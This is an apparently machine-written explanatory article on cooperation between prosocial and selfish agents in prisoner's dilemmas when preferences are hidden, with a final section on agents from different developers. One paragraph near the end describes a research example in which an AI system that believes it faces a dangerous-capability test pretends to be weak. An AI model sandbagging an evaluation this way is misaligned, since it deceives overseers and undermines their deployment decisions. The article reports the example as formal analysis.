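# Prosocial and selfish types of artificial agents: cooperation in sequential games when preferences are hidden

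## Types, concern for a partner's payoff, and equilibrium

Two agents, whether people, firms or computer programs, can often both gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to let the other cooperate alone. Whether it makes sense for an agent to cooperate then depends on how much its partner cares about the agent's payoff, which usually only the partner knows. Game theorists model this by giving each agent a private *type*. A *selfish* type cares only about its own payoff, while a *prosocial* type also gains from its partner's payoff or from mutual cooperation itself. Theorists then look for an *equilibrium*, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour, given what it believes about the other.

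### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player gets T for defecting on a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many authors, including Edalat, Ghoroghi and Sakellariou (2012) in *Multi-games and a double game extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, also require that R > (T + S)/2, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

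Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who expects the other to cooperate gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A player who expects the other to defect gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so two selfish players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

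The game is "cooperative" only in the sense that the players can gain jointly. Cooperative game theory is a different subject, which, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, assumes that groups of players can enforce their agreements. Players in the prisoner's dilemma cannot make binding contracts. If they could, they could agree to cooperate, and their concern for each other's payoffs would matter much less.

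The players can also move in turn, so that the second sees the first's choice before making its own. Backward induction solves such a game from its last move. A selfish second mover gets 4 rather than 3 by defecting on a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 by defecting on a defector, so it defects whatever the first mover did. A selfish first mover who knows this expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects too, and taking turns does not help two players who know each other to be selfish.

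### Three ways to write down concern

The simplest way to make a player prosocial is to add some fraction of its partner's payoff to its own:

u = own payoff + α × partner's payoff

The *concern weight* α is how much a player values one unit of its partner's payoff relative to one unit of its own. A selfish player has α = 0, and a player with α = 1 values both payoffs equally. A player with a negative α is spiteful and will give up some of its own payoff to lower its partner's.

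The *bonus* form leaves the partner's payoff out of it. The player gets an extra amount b when both cooperate and is otherwise selfish. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's numbers, the outcomes are worth the following to each kind of player:

| Outcome | Selfish | Concern weight α | Bonus b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 + 3α | 3 + b |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 + α | 1 |
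| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 4α | 0 |

A player with concern weight α prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 3 + 3α > 4, and with a defector if 4α > 1 + α. Both conditions reduce to α > 1/3, so in this game the player's preferred move doesn't depend on its partner's. A selfish first mover who knows that the second mover has α = 0.5 should therefore defect and collect 4, because the second mover will prefer to cooperate even after a defection.

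The two thresholds coincide only because of the payoffs chosen. In general, the player cooperates with a cooperator if α > (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector if α > (P − S)/(T − P). If P is 2 instead of 1, these thresholds become 1/3 and 1. A player with α between them is a *conditional cooperator*, one that prefers to cooperate only if its partner does. If P is 0.5, the order of the thresholds reverses, and a player with α = 0.2 defects against cooperators but cooperates with defectors, which is the opposite of reciprocity.

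The bonus form is simpler. Any player with b above T − R (here, above 1) is a conditional cooperator. It prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, but it defects against a defector because it cannot earn the bonus. Even a selfish first mover cooperates if it knows that it faces such a player, since it gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) builds on a preference of this kind, with each player unsure how much its partner values mutual cooperation.

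A dislike of unequal outcomes has much the same effect as a bonus. *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) models players who lose some utility for each unit they finish ahead of their partner and some for each unit they finish behind. With the payoffs above, a second mover who loses more than a quarter of a unit of utility for each unit of its lead prefers both players getting 3 to getting 4 while its partner gets 0. It still defects if the first mover defects. Duffy and Muñoz-García prove that when the players know each other's preferences, the first mover cooperates only if the second mover's aversion to being ahead is strong enough.

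"Prosocial" therefore covers both unconditional altruists and conditional cooperators. A selfish agent that moves first does best to exploit an unconditional altruist but to cooperate with a conditional cooperator, so the meaning of any claim that prosocial preferences sustain cooperation depends on the formula that defines those preferences.

Psychologists prefer to express concern for a partner's payoff as an angle, the *social value orientation*. A player with angle θ gives weight cos θ to its own payoff and sin θ to its partner's. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) credits this representation to Griesinger and Livingston (1973). For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing both weights by cos θ leaves the player's choices unchanged and gives a weight of 1 on its own payoff and tan θ on its partner's, so the concern weight α equals tan θ. An angle of 0° means α = 0, and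 45° means α = 1. Researchers usually draw the line between individualists and prosocial people at about 22.45°, or α = 0.41. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player switches from defecting to cooperating at a slightly smaller angle, 18.4°.

The angle is useful because there is a standard way to measure it in people. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a set of choices in which a person allots money to themselves and to someone else who has no say. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) give the scoring rule: subtract 50 from the average amount allotted to each side, divide the other's figure by one's own, and take the arctangent. Someone who allots an average of 80 to themselves and 65 to the other scores arctan(15/30), or 26.6°, which would make α one half. However, the score summarises choices, so it gives the person's concern weight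 only to the extent that they choose as the linear formula prescribes.

Designers can set the angle of an artificial agent. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, built learning agents with angles of 0° and 45° and trained them on Coins, a game in which two players collect coins of two colours. Picking up any coin earns a player 1, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's payoff by 2. Taking such a coin is therefore worth 1 − 2α, which is a loss for any agent with α above one half. The selfish agents (0°) learned to take every coin they could reach, and their joint return stayed near zero. The agents at 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and their joint return rose markedly.

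Notation varies between papers. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which also deals with learning agents, uses α for the weight on an agent's *own* reward and β for the weight on the others' rewards, so the concern weight there is β/α.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, acknowledges the limits of all these linear forms. Both payoffs must be in comparable units, which is a bigger problem when two developers have each chosen a reward scale for their own agent than when two people play for a few dollars. Linearity is also only an approximation, and Levine considers it unsuitable when stakes are large.

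A fixed weight also failed to fit Levine's data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Levine inferred from the refusals how spiteful the population must be, and found that proposers facing such a population should have demanded considerably more than they did. Levine therefore let a player's weight depend on its opponent's as well. The weight becomes (a + λa′)/(1 + λ), where a is the player's own coefficient of altruism, a′ is the coefficient it believes its opponent to have, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the opponent's coefficient counts. The weight reduces to a when λ = 0. When λ is positive, people are nicer to those they believe are nice, so their preferences depend on their beliefs about their partner.

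### When the weight is private

So far each player has known the other's preferences. When at least one does not, the game has *incomplete information*. For a long time theorists had no good way to handle such games, because what a player should do depends on what it believes about its partner's concern weight, on what it believes the partner believes about the player's own weight, on what it believes the partner believes about those beliefs, and so on without end.

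The economist John Harsanyi solved this problem in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) by replacing the original game with one that begins with a lottery. Nature draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player learns its own type, but not the others', before play begins. Because the lottery is part of the rules, all the players know the rules but don't fully observe one of the moves. Game theory already had tools for games with unobserved moves. Harsanyi also offered a more concrete interpretation, in which nature draws each player from a population with a mixture of types in known proportions.

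A type in Harsanyi's sense can include anything a player privately knows, such as a firm's costs, its financial resources, or how much it has found out about a rival. Here the type is only the player's concern for its partner's payoff. Edalat and colleagues gave each player in a prisoner's dilemma a "social coefficient" between 0 and 1. The other player knows only the probability distribution of this coefficient. Levine also treated a player's coefficient of altruism as private information.

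A player's *prior* is the probability it assigns to its partner being prosocial before seeing the partner act. Harsanyi's construction assumes that all players start from the same distribution, the *common prior*. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* recounts criticism of this assumption. Harsanyi himself treated the case in which players' beliefs are inconsistent with one another as a separate problem.

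About two decades later, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1988) applied Harsanyi's kind of game, called a Bayesian game, to hidden altruism. In *Private incentives in social dilemmas*, they studied public goods that a group gets either whole or not at all, depending on who contributes. Each member has altruistic preferences that the others do not know precisely. Social psychologists had explained contributions by greed, fear and trust. Palfrey and Rosenthal wanted a theory that made testable predictions, and they found support for theirs in existing experiments in which people chose whether to contribute. Soon afterwards, as Duffy and Muñoz-García note, Bolle and Ockenfels (1990) studied the prisoner's dilemma between players who cannot observe each other's altruism.

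An artificial agent's preferences can be hidden even when its concern for others is a number that somebody typed in, because its partner may have no way of reading that number. An agent that deals with another company's product normally sees its messages and moves but not its training objective, and training may not have produced the concern that the developer intended. The agent also cannot assume that its partner resembles itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a program that cooperates only if it finds that its opponent's code is identical to its own. They judge it to be of limited practical use, partly because AIs that serve different owners might have very different code.

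Asking the partner about its type does not help much either. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, borrows a list of reasons why rational states go to war. One of them is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. In the literature on war, that information is usually about a state's chance of winning, not its concern for the other side. But a selfish agent that profits from its partner's cooperation has a similar incentive to describe itself as prosocial.

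Programs, unlike people, can be written to read or simulate each other before they choose. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe such programs, some of which cooperate in equilibrium even though the people who submit them are selfish. Hidden types would matter much less if agents could inspect each other this thoroughly. When they can't, an agent's best evidence about its partner is the partner's behavior.

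### Learning from a move

Suppose an agent believes its partner is prosocial with probability 0.3. Prosocial agents always cooperate, and selfish ones cooperate half the time. If the partner cooperates, how much should the agent change that probability?

Bayes' rule compares the ways in which the observation could have come about. A prosocial partner that cooperates has probability 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. A selfish partner that happens to cooperate has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The chance of seeing cooperation at all is therefore 0.65, and the part of it due to prosocial partners is

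0.3 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46

This is the *posterior*, the belief after the evidence. One cooperative act has noticeably raised the belief that the partner is prosocial, but the partner is still more likely to be selfish. If selfish agents cooperate half the time, independently in each round, a second cooperative act raises the belief to 0.63 and a third to 0.77. A single defection lowers it to zero, since prosocial agents in this example never defect.

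How much an act reveals depends on what selfish agents do. With the prior held at 0.3 and prosocial agents always cooperating:

| Selfish agents cooperate | Chance of seeing cooperation | Belief after cooperation | Belief after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.30 | Bayes' rule gives none |
| Half the time | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Never | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

The top row shows *pooling*, in which both types act alike, so the observer learns nothing. The bottom row shows *separating*, in which the types act differently, so a single move reveals the type. The middle row shows an intermediate case.

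The example assumed that selfish agents cooperate half the time. In a full analysis, that rate has to be one a selfish agent would choose. Its choice depends on how its partner will respond, which depends on what the partner infers from the act, so behaviour and beliefs have to be solved for together. The standard solution is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for each point at which a player moves. Every move must be optimal for the player who makes it, given that player's beliefs and the strategies the others will follow from there on. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. For a selfish agent to cooperate exactly half the time, cooperating and defecting must give it the same expected payoff; otherwise it would always choose the better one.

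Bayes' rule does not apply to moves that have probability zero in equilibrium. If both types always cooperate, an observer who sees a defection would have to divide zero by zero, so the definition allows any belief about who defected. That belief may determine whether the equilibrium holds, because a selfish agent may be cooperating only to avoid what its partner would conclude from a defection. Theorists therefore restrict these beliefs. Levine, for example, checks that a player who sees an unexpected move attributes it to the type that loses least by making it.

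Rasmusen (2005) observes in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* that in games with several moves, earlier moves may convey private information to players who move later. A selfish agent that expects further dealings may therefore benefit from imitating a prosocial one. In a single exchange, the second mover has no such reason to imitate. The types separate when the first mover cooperates, because a selfish second mover defects and a conditional cooperator does not, but by then the first mover has already had to choose using only its prior.

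## A single exchange: moving at the same time or in turn

A first mover with only its prior must predict the second mover's reply, so it makes sense to start with that reply.

### What makes a second mover cooperate

A player with concern weight α cooperates with a cooperator if α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector if α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P). Each threshold is the amount the second mover gives up for each unit its partner gains. If it cooperates with a cooperator, it gives up T − R and its partner gains R − S. If it cooperates with a defector, it gives up P − S and its partner gains T − P. An agent with a fixed α helps whenever the threshold is at most α, whether or not its partner has been cooperative.

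With the common textbook payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the price is 2/3 after cooperation and only 1/4 after defection. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, it is 1/3 after cooperation and 1 after defection. An agent with α = 0.5 therefore behaves in opposite ways in the two games:

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | First mover | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Reply at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
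| 5, 3, 1, 0 | Cooperates | 4.5 | 5 | Defect |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defects | 2.5 | 1.5 | Cooperate |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | Cooperates | 4.5 | 4 | Cooperate |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | Defects | 2 | 3 | Defect |

This agent is prosocial, since it values its partner's payoff half as much as its own. But in the first game it defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, so it is not a conditional cooperator there, although it does reciprocate in the second game.

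Which pattern is possible depends on whether T − R or P − S is larger. Researchers call T − R *greed*, because it is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and P − S *fear*, because it is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. A conditional cooperator needs an α above the first threshold and below the second, so the first must be lower. Cross-multiplying gives (T − R)(T − P) < (P − S)(R − S). Since T − P equals greed plus R − P, and R − S equals fear plus R − P, both sides have the form x² + x(R − P), with greed as x on the left and fear as x on the right. The inequality therefore holds exactly when fear exceeds greed. If greed is larger, no fixed concern weight can produce conditional cooperation.

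People respond to the price of replying to cooperation with cooperation. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had 138 online workers and 152 students play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas, with no feedback until the end. Participants stated in advance how they would reply to cooperation and to defection. R was always 500, and the price ranged from 0.21 to 0.94. Between 27% and 48% of participants were conditional cooperators, depending on the game. The share was higher when the second mover gained less by defecting, and when defection cost the first mover more. Over 70% of participants changed their strategy at least once, so a conditional cooperator in one game may well be a free-rider in the next.

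Selfish people who make random errors could produce a similar pattern, because they would err more often when errors reduce their payoff only slightly. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 64 games, enough to estimate each person's concern weight and error rate separately. They found a significantly positive concern weight for 66% of second movers. Another 12% always took the higher payoff after cooperation, and 6% always cooperated.

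A single concern weight still can't explain all of the behavior. In three of the eight games in the first study, greed was 300 and fear was only between 110 and 220, so a fixed α rules out conditional cooperation. Yet more than a quarter of participants conditionally cooperated in every game. Some of this may be error, but people would also behave this way if they cared about a partner who had cooperated, or who would end up with less than they did, and cared much less about one who had just defected on them.

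### The first mover's gamble

In the second game, with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose that a share p of agents are prosocial, with α = 0.5, and the rest are selfish. Prosocial second movers copy the first mover's choice, while selfish ones always defect.

A prosocial first mover values mutual cooperation at 4.5, mutual defection at 3, and being exploited at 2 (it gets nothing itself, but its partner's 4 counts for half). It cooperates if

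4.5p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 3

which means p ≥ 0.4. A selfish first mover gets 3 if its partner reciprocates and 0 if not, against a certain 2 from defecting, so it cooperates if p ≥ 2/3. These numbers are *trust thresholds*, the lowest probability of a cooperative response at which it pays to cooperate first. When second movers always answer defection with defection, the general formula is

p* = [(P − S) − α(T − P)] / [(R − S) − α(T − R)]

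An agent that cares about its partner thus has a lower trust threshold than a selfish agent, even if it knows no more about the partner. This is mainly because being exploited is less bad for an agent that puts some value on the exploiter's gain.

Between 0.4 and 2/3, only prosocial first movers cooperate, so the first move reveals the mover's type. Above 2/3, both types cooperate, so a second mover that sees cooperation learns nothing about its partner. With these preferences, knowing the partner's type would not change the second mover's reply in a single exchange, because the reply depends on the first mover's action and not on its type.

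### If both move at once

Now suppose that neither agent sees the other's move before choosing its own. Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. A prosocial agent gets 4.5q + 2(1 − q) on average by cooperating and 4q + 3(1 − q) by defecting, so it cooperates only if q ≥ 2/3. A selfish agent always defects. Since only prosocial agents cooperate, q cannot exceed p, the share of agents who are prosocial, so cooperation is impossible unless p is at least 2/3.

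Even then, the agents may not cooperate. If every agent expects all the others to defect, q is zero and defecting is each agent's best response. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium no matter how many agents are prosocial. The next table gives the probability that a randomly matched pair cooperates.

| Prosocial share p | Moving in turn | At once, best equilibrium | At once, worst equilibrium |
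|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0 |

Moving in turn helps because it reduces what the first mover can get by defecting on a prosocial partner. An agent that does so gets 4 in simultaneous play, but only 2 when the partner can see the defection and respond. For a prosocial first mover, cooperating with a prosocial partner is therefore worth 1.5 more than defecting (4.5 against 3), compared with 0.5 more in simultaneous play (4.5 against 4). The loss from meeting a selfish partner is 1 in both cases. The trust threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 1/2.5 = 0.4 when agents move in turn and 1/1.5 = 2/3 when they move at the same time.

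Moving in turn gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate that it lacks in simultaneous play. The second mover runs no risk because it already knows what its partner has done. Mutual defection stops being self-fulfilling once p exceeds 0.4. A prosocial first mover needs to consider only how the second mover will reply, not what it expected.

All of this depends on second movers who reciprocate. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, prosocial agents with α = 0.5 reach mutual cooperation more often when they move at the same time than when they move in turn. When moving at the same time, a prosocial agent cooperates as long as its partner's chance of cooperating is at most 2/3. If half of all agents are prosocial, every prosocial agent therefore cooperates, and a quarter of pairs reach mutual cooperation. When agents move in turn, no pair does, because a second mover that sees cooperation defects. A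 prosocial first mover also becomes less cooperative as the prosocial share p rises. It cooperates only if p is below 2/7, and otherwise defects in the hope that its partner will cooperate anyway.

Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, compared how students and female prison inmates cooperated when moving at the same time and in turn. When both players moved at once, 37% of students cooperated, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013), and 63% did so as first movers in the sequential game. Among inmates, 55% cooperated in the simultaneous game, and moving first made no significant difference. Khadjavi and Lange found that students and inmates behaved identically as second movers. The two groups therefore faced the same prospect of reciprocation, but only the students' behaviour fits the calculation above. Perhaps the inmates expected something different from their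 partners, or cooperated for reasons that had little to do with expectations.

Turn-taking also helps when the same players meet repeatedly. Suetens (2020) reports that it raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points in indefinitely repeated games with intermediate incentives. In the theoretical model in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, such gains arise partly because turn-taking reduces the problems that private information causes.

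### Two equilibria from the same payoffs

So far all prosocial agents have had the same concern weight. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies simultaneous play when α can take any value in a range and each player knows only its own. A player that expects cooperation with probability q cooperates if its α is at least

α(q) = [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

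The numerator is the player's expected loss from cooperating and the denominator is the partner's expected gain, so the ratio is again the loss per unit of the partner's gain. At q = 1 and q = 0 it reduces to the two thresholds for second movers. The partner's concern weight matters only through its effect on q. Edalat and colleagues found an equilibrium of the same form in an example with four possible types, two that always defect and two that always cooperate.

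With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cutoff is (1 + q)/(4 − q), which rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as the player's expectation of cooperation, q, rises from 0 to 1. Whenever greed exceeds fear, an agent that expects others to cooperate is more tempted to exploit them. This keeps cooperation at a single intermediate level, because any increase in expected cooperation makes some players stop cooperating. In Hashidate's example, T is 10, R is 5, P is 1 and S is 0, and concern weights are spread evenly between 1/9 and 1. In the only equilibrium where both players use the same cutoff, each cooperates with a probability of 57%.

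With payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, the cutoff is (2 − q)/(2 + q), which falls from 1 to 1/3 as q rises from 0 to 1. Optimism now makes players more willing to cooperate. Hashidate works through this game (with 2 subtracted from every payoff, which makes no difference) for concern weights spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The share of players above the cutoff is then 3q/(2 + q). In equilibrium this share must equal q, which happens only at q = 0 and q = 1. Either everybody cooperates or nobody does, and both outcomes are consistent with the same payoffs and the same correct prior.

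Universal defection is the less robust of the two equilibria, because it lasts only as long as players expect no cooperation at all. If players expect 10% cooperation, 14% of them will want to cooperate. If they then expect 14%, 20% will want to, and the share keeps rising. Each update in expectations multiplies the odds of cooperation by 1.5.

The example has no selfish players so far. If a share s of the population is selfish and the rest are spread between 1/3 and 1 as before, the condition becomes q = (1 − s) × 3q/(2 + q), and its nonzero solution is q = 1 − 3s. If 10% of players are selfish, cooperation drops to 70%, because another 20% now defect out of caution. If a third are selfish, cooperation disappears.

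Such a population cooperates far more when players move in turn than when they move at the same time. If 30% of players are selfish, only 10% of players cooperate in the best simultaneous equilibrium, and 1% of pairs reach mutual cooperation. When the same players move in turn, every first mover cooperates, because a 70% chance of reciprocation is enough even for a selfish one. Every second mover that isn't selfish reciprocates, so 70% of pairs reach mutual cooperation.

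The two equilibria don't require private information about altruism, although Hashidate presents them as a result of it. Two players who know that they both have α = 0.5 value mutual cooperation at 4.5, exploiting the other at 4, mutual defection at 3 and being exploited at 2. Each prefers to do whatever the other does, so they too can get stuck in mutual defection. This can happen because fear exceeds greed, which makes it possible for concerned players to want to match each other. Private information about types affects how much cooperation the better equilibrium can contain.

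Whether people settle into different equilibria of the same game is still unknown. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, who held T, P and S at 7, 2 and 1 and raised R from 3 to 6 across four versions of the game. Cooperation rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. This fits the formula, in which a higher R always lowers the cutoff for a player that expects any cooperation. But greed exceeded fear in the first three versions and equalled it in the fourth, so none of them could have had two equilibria of this kind. As a better test, Hashidate proposes running many separate groups with payoffs where fear exceeds greed. If there are two equilibria, groups should cluster at high and low rates of cooperation rather than around a single average.

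### When players respond to kindness

Agents with a fixed concern weight are indifferent to their partner's motives. In *Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others*, Sohn and Wu (2021) instead model players who want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are unkind. An act is kind to the extent that it gives the other player more than the midpoint between the most and the least the actor could reasonably have given. A player's utility is its own payoff plus k × (its kindness) × (its partner's kindness), where k is its private sensitivity to reciprocity and is zero for a selfish player.

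Their sequential game has T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Greed equals fear in this game, so a fixed concern weight could not produce conditional cooperation. Reciprocity can, because a second mover regards a first mover's defection as unkind and always responds by defecting.

Suppose the first mover cooperates, and that a second mover reciprocates with probability p. The second mover's payoff, averaged over its possible types, is 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p. It would have been 1 if the first mover had defected. The midpoint is (4 − p)/2, so the first mover's kindness is 1 − p/2. The second mover can give its partner 2 or 0, which makes its own kindness 1 or −1. It gets 2 + k(1 − p/2) by cooperating and 3 − k(1 − p/2) by defecting, so it cooperates if

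k ≥ 1/(2 − p)

When the first mover knows that its partner is reciprocal, p is 1 and the threshold is 1. When it thinks that the partner is equally likely to be selfish or reciprocal, the threshold falls to 2/3. Hiding the second mover's type makes a reciprocal second mover more willing to cooperate. Sohn and Wu suggest that the second mover is grateful because the first mover risked meeting a selfish partner.

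In the formula, though, the extra kindness comes from the 3 that a selfish second mover would have taken. It exists only because players judge an action's kindness by its average effect on all the types they might have been. Sohn and Wu defend this choice by arguing that a first mover who doesn't know its partner's type shouldn't get credit or blame for the effect on that type alone. That is reasonable as ethics, but whether people feel gratitude this way is an empirical question.

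If the second mover is at least as likely to be reciprocal as selfish, and sensitive enough to reciprocate, even a selfish first mover cooperates. If both players are more likely to be selfish than reciprocal, neither ever cooperates. When the second mover is probably selfish but the first mover is probably reciprocal, a reciprocal first mover may still cooperate if it is sensitive enough.

Hidden types do much more damage when these players move at once. A player then regards its partner as kind only if the partner cooperates with a probability q above one half, and needs k ≥ 1/[2(2q − 1)] to cooperate. Sohn and Wu spread k evenly between 0.45 and 0.95. When players know each other's types, both cooperate if both have k of at least 0.5, which is true of 81% of pairs. When types are private, cooperation falls apart step by step:

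- A tenth of players have k below 0.5 and will certainly defect. With q at most 0.9, a player needs k of at least 0.625 to cooperate.
- That rules out 35% of players. With q at most 0.65, the required k rises to about 1.67.
- Nobody has a k that high, so nobody cooperates.

A small minority of insensitive players is therefore enough to destroy cooperation among players who would nearly all have cooperated with someone they knew. If the same players move in turn, the condition k ≥ 1/(2 − p) is consistent with p of about 0.53. That is just enough for first movers to cooperate, and both players cooperate in slightly more than half of all pairs.

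The comparison of greed and fear also matters in this model. Sohn and Wu prove that in simultaneous play, revealing the players' types never lowers the highest achievable rate of mutual cooperation if fear is at least as large as greed. When greed is much larger, hiding types can raise that rate slightly. With T = 9.9, R = 5, P = 0.1 and S = 0, and k spread between 0.1 and 1.6, the rate is 64% when players know each other's types and about 67% when they don't. Cooperating with someone who might defect is a bigger gift in that game, and reciprocal players value giving it to a partner they consider kind overall.

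### Doubts about the common prior

Every equilibrium so far assumes that the players start from the same probabilities over types. That is hard to justify for two strangers, or for two programs from different companies. Hashidate drops the assumption and requires only that each player does the best it can given its own belief about the other, even if the beliefs differ or are wrong.

Mistaken optimism can then sustain cooperation. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose that only 30% of agents have α = 0.5 and the rest are selfish. Under a correct common prior, nobody cooperates in simultaneous play. But if two prosocial agents meet and each believes its partner will cooperate with probability 0.8, both cooperate and get 3 each. In a single exchange, neither discovers that it was too optimistic about the population.

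In simultaneous play of this game, an agent with α below 1/3 never cooperates and an agent with α above 1 always does, whatever they believe about the other player. For agents in between, either choice is optimal under some belief, so a theory that puts no restrictions on beliefs can't predict what they will do unless somebody measures their beliefs independently. Hashidate's conclusion that beliefs about other players' altruism matter more for cooperation than the altruism itself is therefore true only of agents in this middle range.

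A player may also distrust its own belief. Hashidate models this with a method from robust control, the study of decisions that hold up when the decision-maker's model is wrong. The player considers distributions of types that are worse for it than the one it believes in, but gives them less weight the more they differ from that belief. A confidence parameter sets how sharply the weight falls. The player sticks to its original belief when confidence is very high and acts on something close to the worst case when it is very low.

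Hashidate's numerical example again uses T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. The player initially believes there is a 0.64 probability that its partner's α exceeds a benchmark of 0.43. Doubt lowers this probability to 0.57 when confidence is 20, to 0.36 when it is 5 and to 0.01 when it is 1. The probability falls below one half when confidence is below about 10.3, and according to Hashidate, cooperation then unravels.

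The example doesn't support this conclusion. Greed is 5 and fear is 1, and Hashidate's own cutoff formula implies that a player in such a game needs *less* concern to cooperate as it becomes more pessimistic about its partner. The calculation doesn't show this because it only tests whether the partner's α is above the benchmark. Hashidate acknowledges that this shortcut leaves out the partner's equilibrium response.

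The argument holds when fear exceeds greed. One example is the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 and a player with α = 0.5 who expects cooperation with probability 0.8. Since 0.8 is above 2/3, the player cooperates if it trusts its belief. Cooperating is worth 4.5 to it if its partner cooperates and 2 if not, while defecting is worth 4 or 3, so worst-case thinking lowers the value of cooperating more than the value of defecting. If the player applies the same kind of doubt to both options, it switches to defection once its confidence falls below about 2.5, even though its concern for its partner and its best guess about its partner haven't changed.

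This leads to the testable prediction that, among people with the same social value orientation and the same stated belief about their partner, those who are more confident in the belief should cooperate more often. The effect should depend on fear being larger than greed, so an experiment would need to include some payoffs where it is larger and some where it is not.

### Agents from different developers

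Multiple equilibria and differing priors are a practical problem for developers who build agents separately. Suppose two companies each train an agent with α = 0.5 against copies of itself in the simultaneous game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0. One population settles on cooperation and the other on defection. Both outcomes are equilibria, so each company could truthfully report that its agent responds optimally to the partners it has met. When the two agents meet, the first cooperates, the second defects, and the first gets a payoff of 0, even though both agents care equally about each other's payoffs.

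Differing priors can have the same result. If one agent expects cooperation with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3, the first cooperates and the second defects. The first agent might also conclude that its partner is selfish, when the partner was only pessimistic. So a developer can't predict how an agent will do against one built elsewhere just by testing it in isolation or measuring its concern for others.

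*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) develops a formal language for games between agents, human or artificial, that disagree about what game they are in. In its example, a person tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, but the system believes the test is for dangerous capabilities. The system also doesn't realise that the person can observe its capabilities directly. A highly capable system therefore pretends to be weak, and the person refuses to deploy it, though they would have deployed an honest system. Each acts sensibly given its beliefs, but the outcome is not an equilibrium of either the game the person is playing or the game the system thinks it is playing.

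Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that beliefs derived from a common prior form a set of measure zero among all possible combinations of beliefs, so beliefs drawn at random would almost never fit a common prior. This result has limited bearing on actual agents, because they don't form their beliefs at random. Two agents that learn from much the same data may come close to a common prior, and developers can try to bring them closer.

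Without a common prior, Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is its best reply to the others' strategies, is also much less appealing. Foxabbott and colleagues show that it can require the AI system to expect random behaviour from the person in the game that the system believes they share. The person is certain that they are not in that game, so nothing they would do there affects their own expected payoff, and the definition allows any behaviour. Foxabbott and colleagues propose limiting how many levels of beliefs about beliefs an agent has. One then finds the best response at the deepest level and works upwards until every agent has a strategy.

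This always gives a rational agent a definite action, but the action can depend on the starting point and the number of levels. In the earlier example with concern weights between 1/3 and 1, an agent that starts by assuming 10% cooperation expects 27% after three steps of reasoning and over 86% after ten. If it starts by assuming no cooperation, it expects none however many steps it takes. Two developers who choose different depths of reasoning or starting assumptions would again produce agents that misjudge each other.

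Developers could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on, for example, a convention for games with two equilibria or a common procedure for turning data that both agents can see into a prior. Averaging the priors that the agents announce would not be enough, because a selfish agent gains from making its partner more optimistic. Full agreement on how the agents form beliefs and choose would remove the problem, but companies that could agree on that much would have little reason to deploy separate agents.

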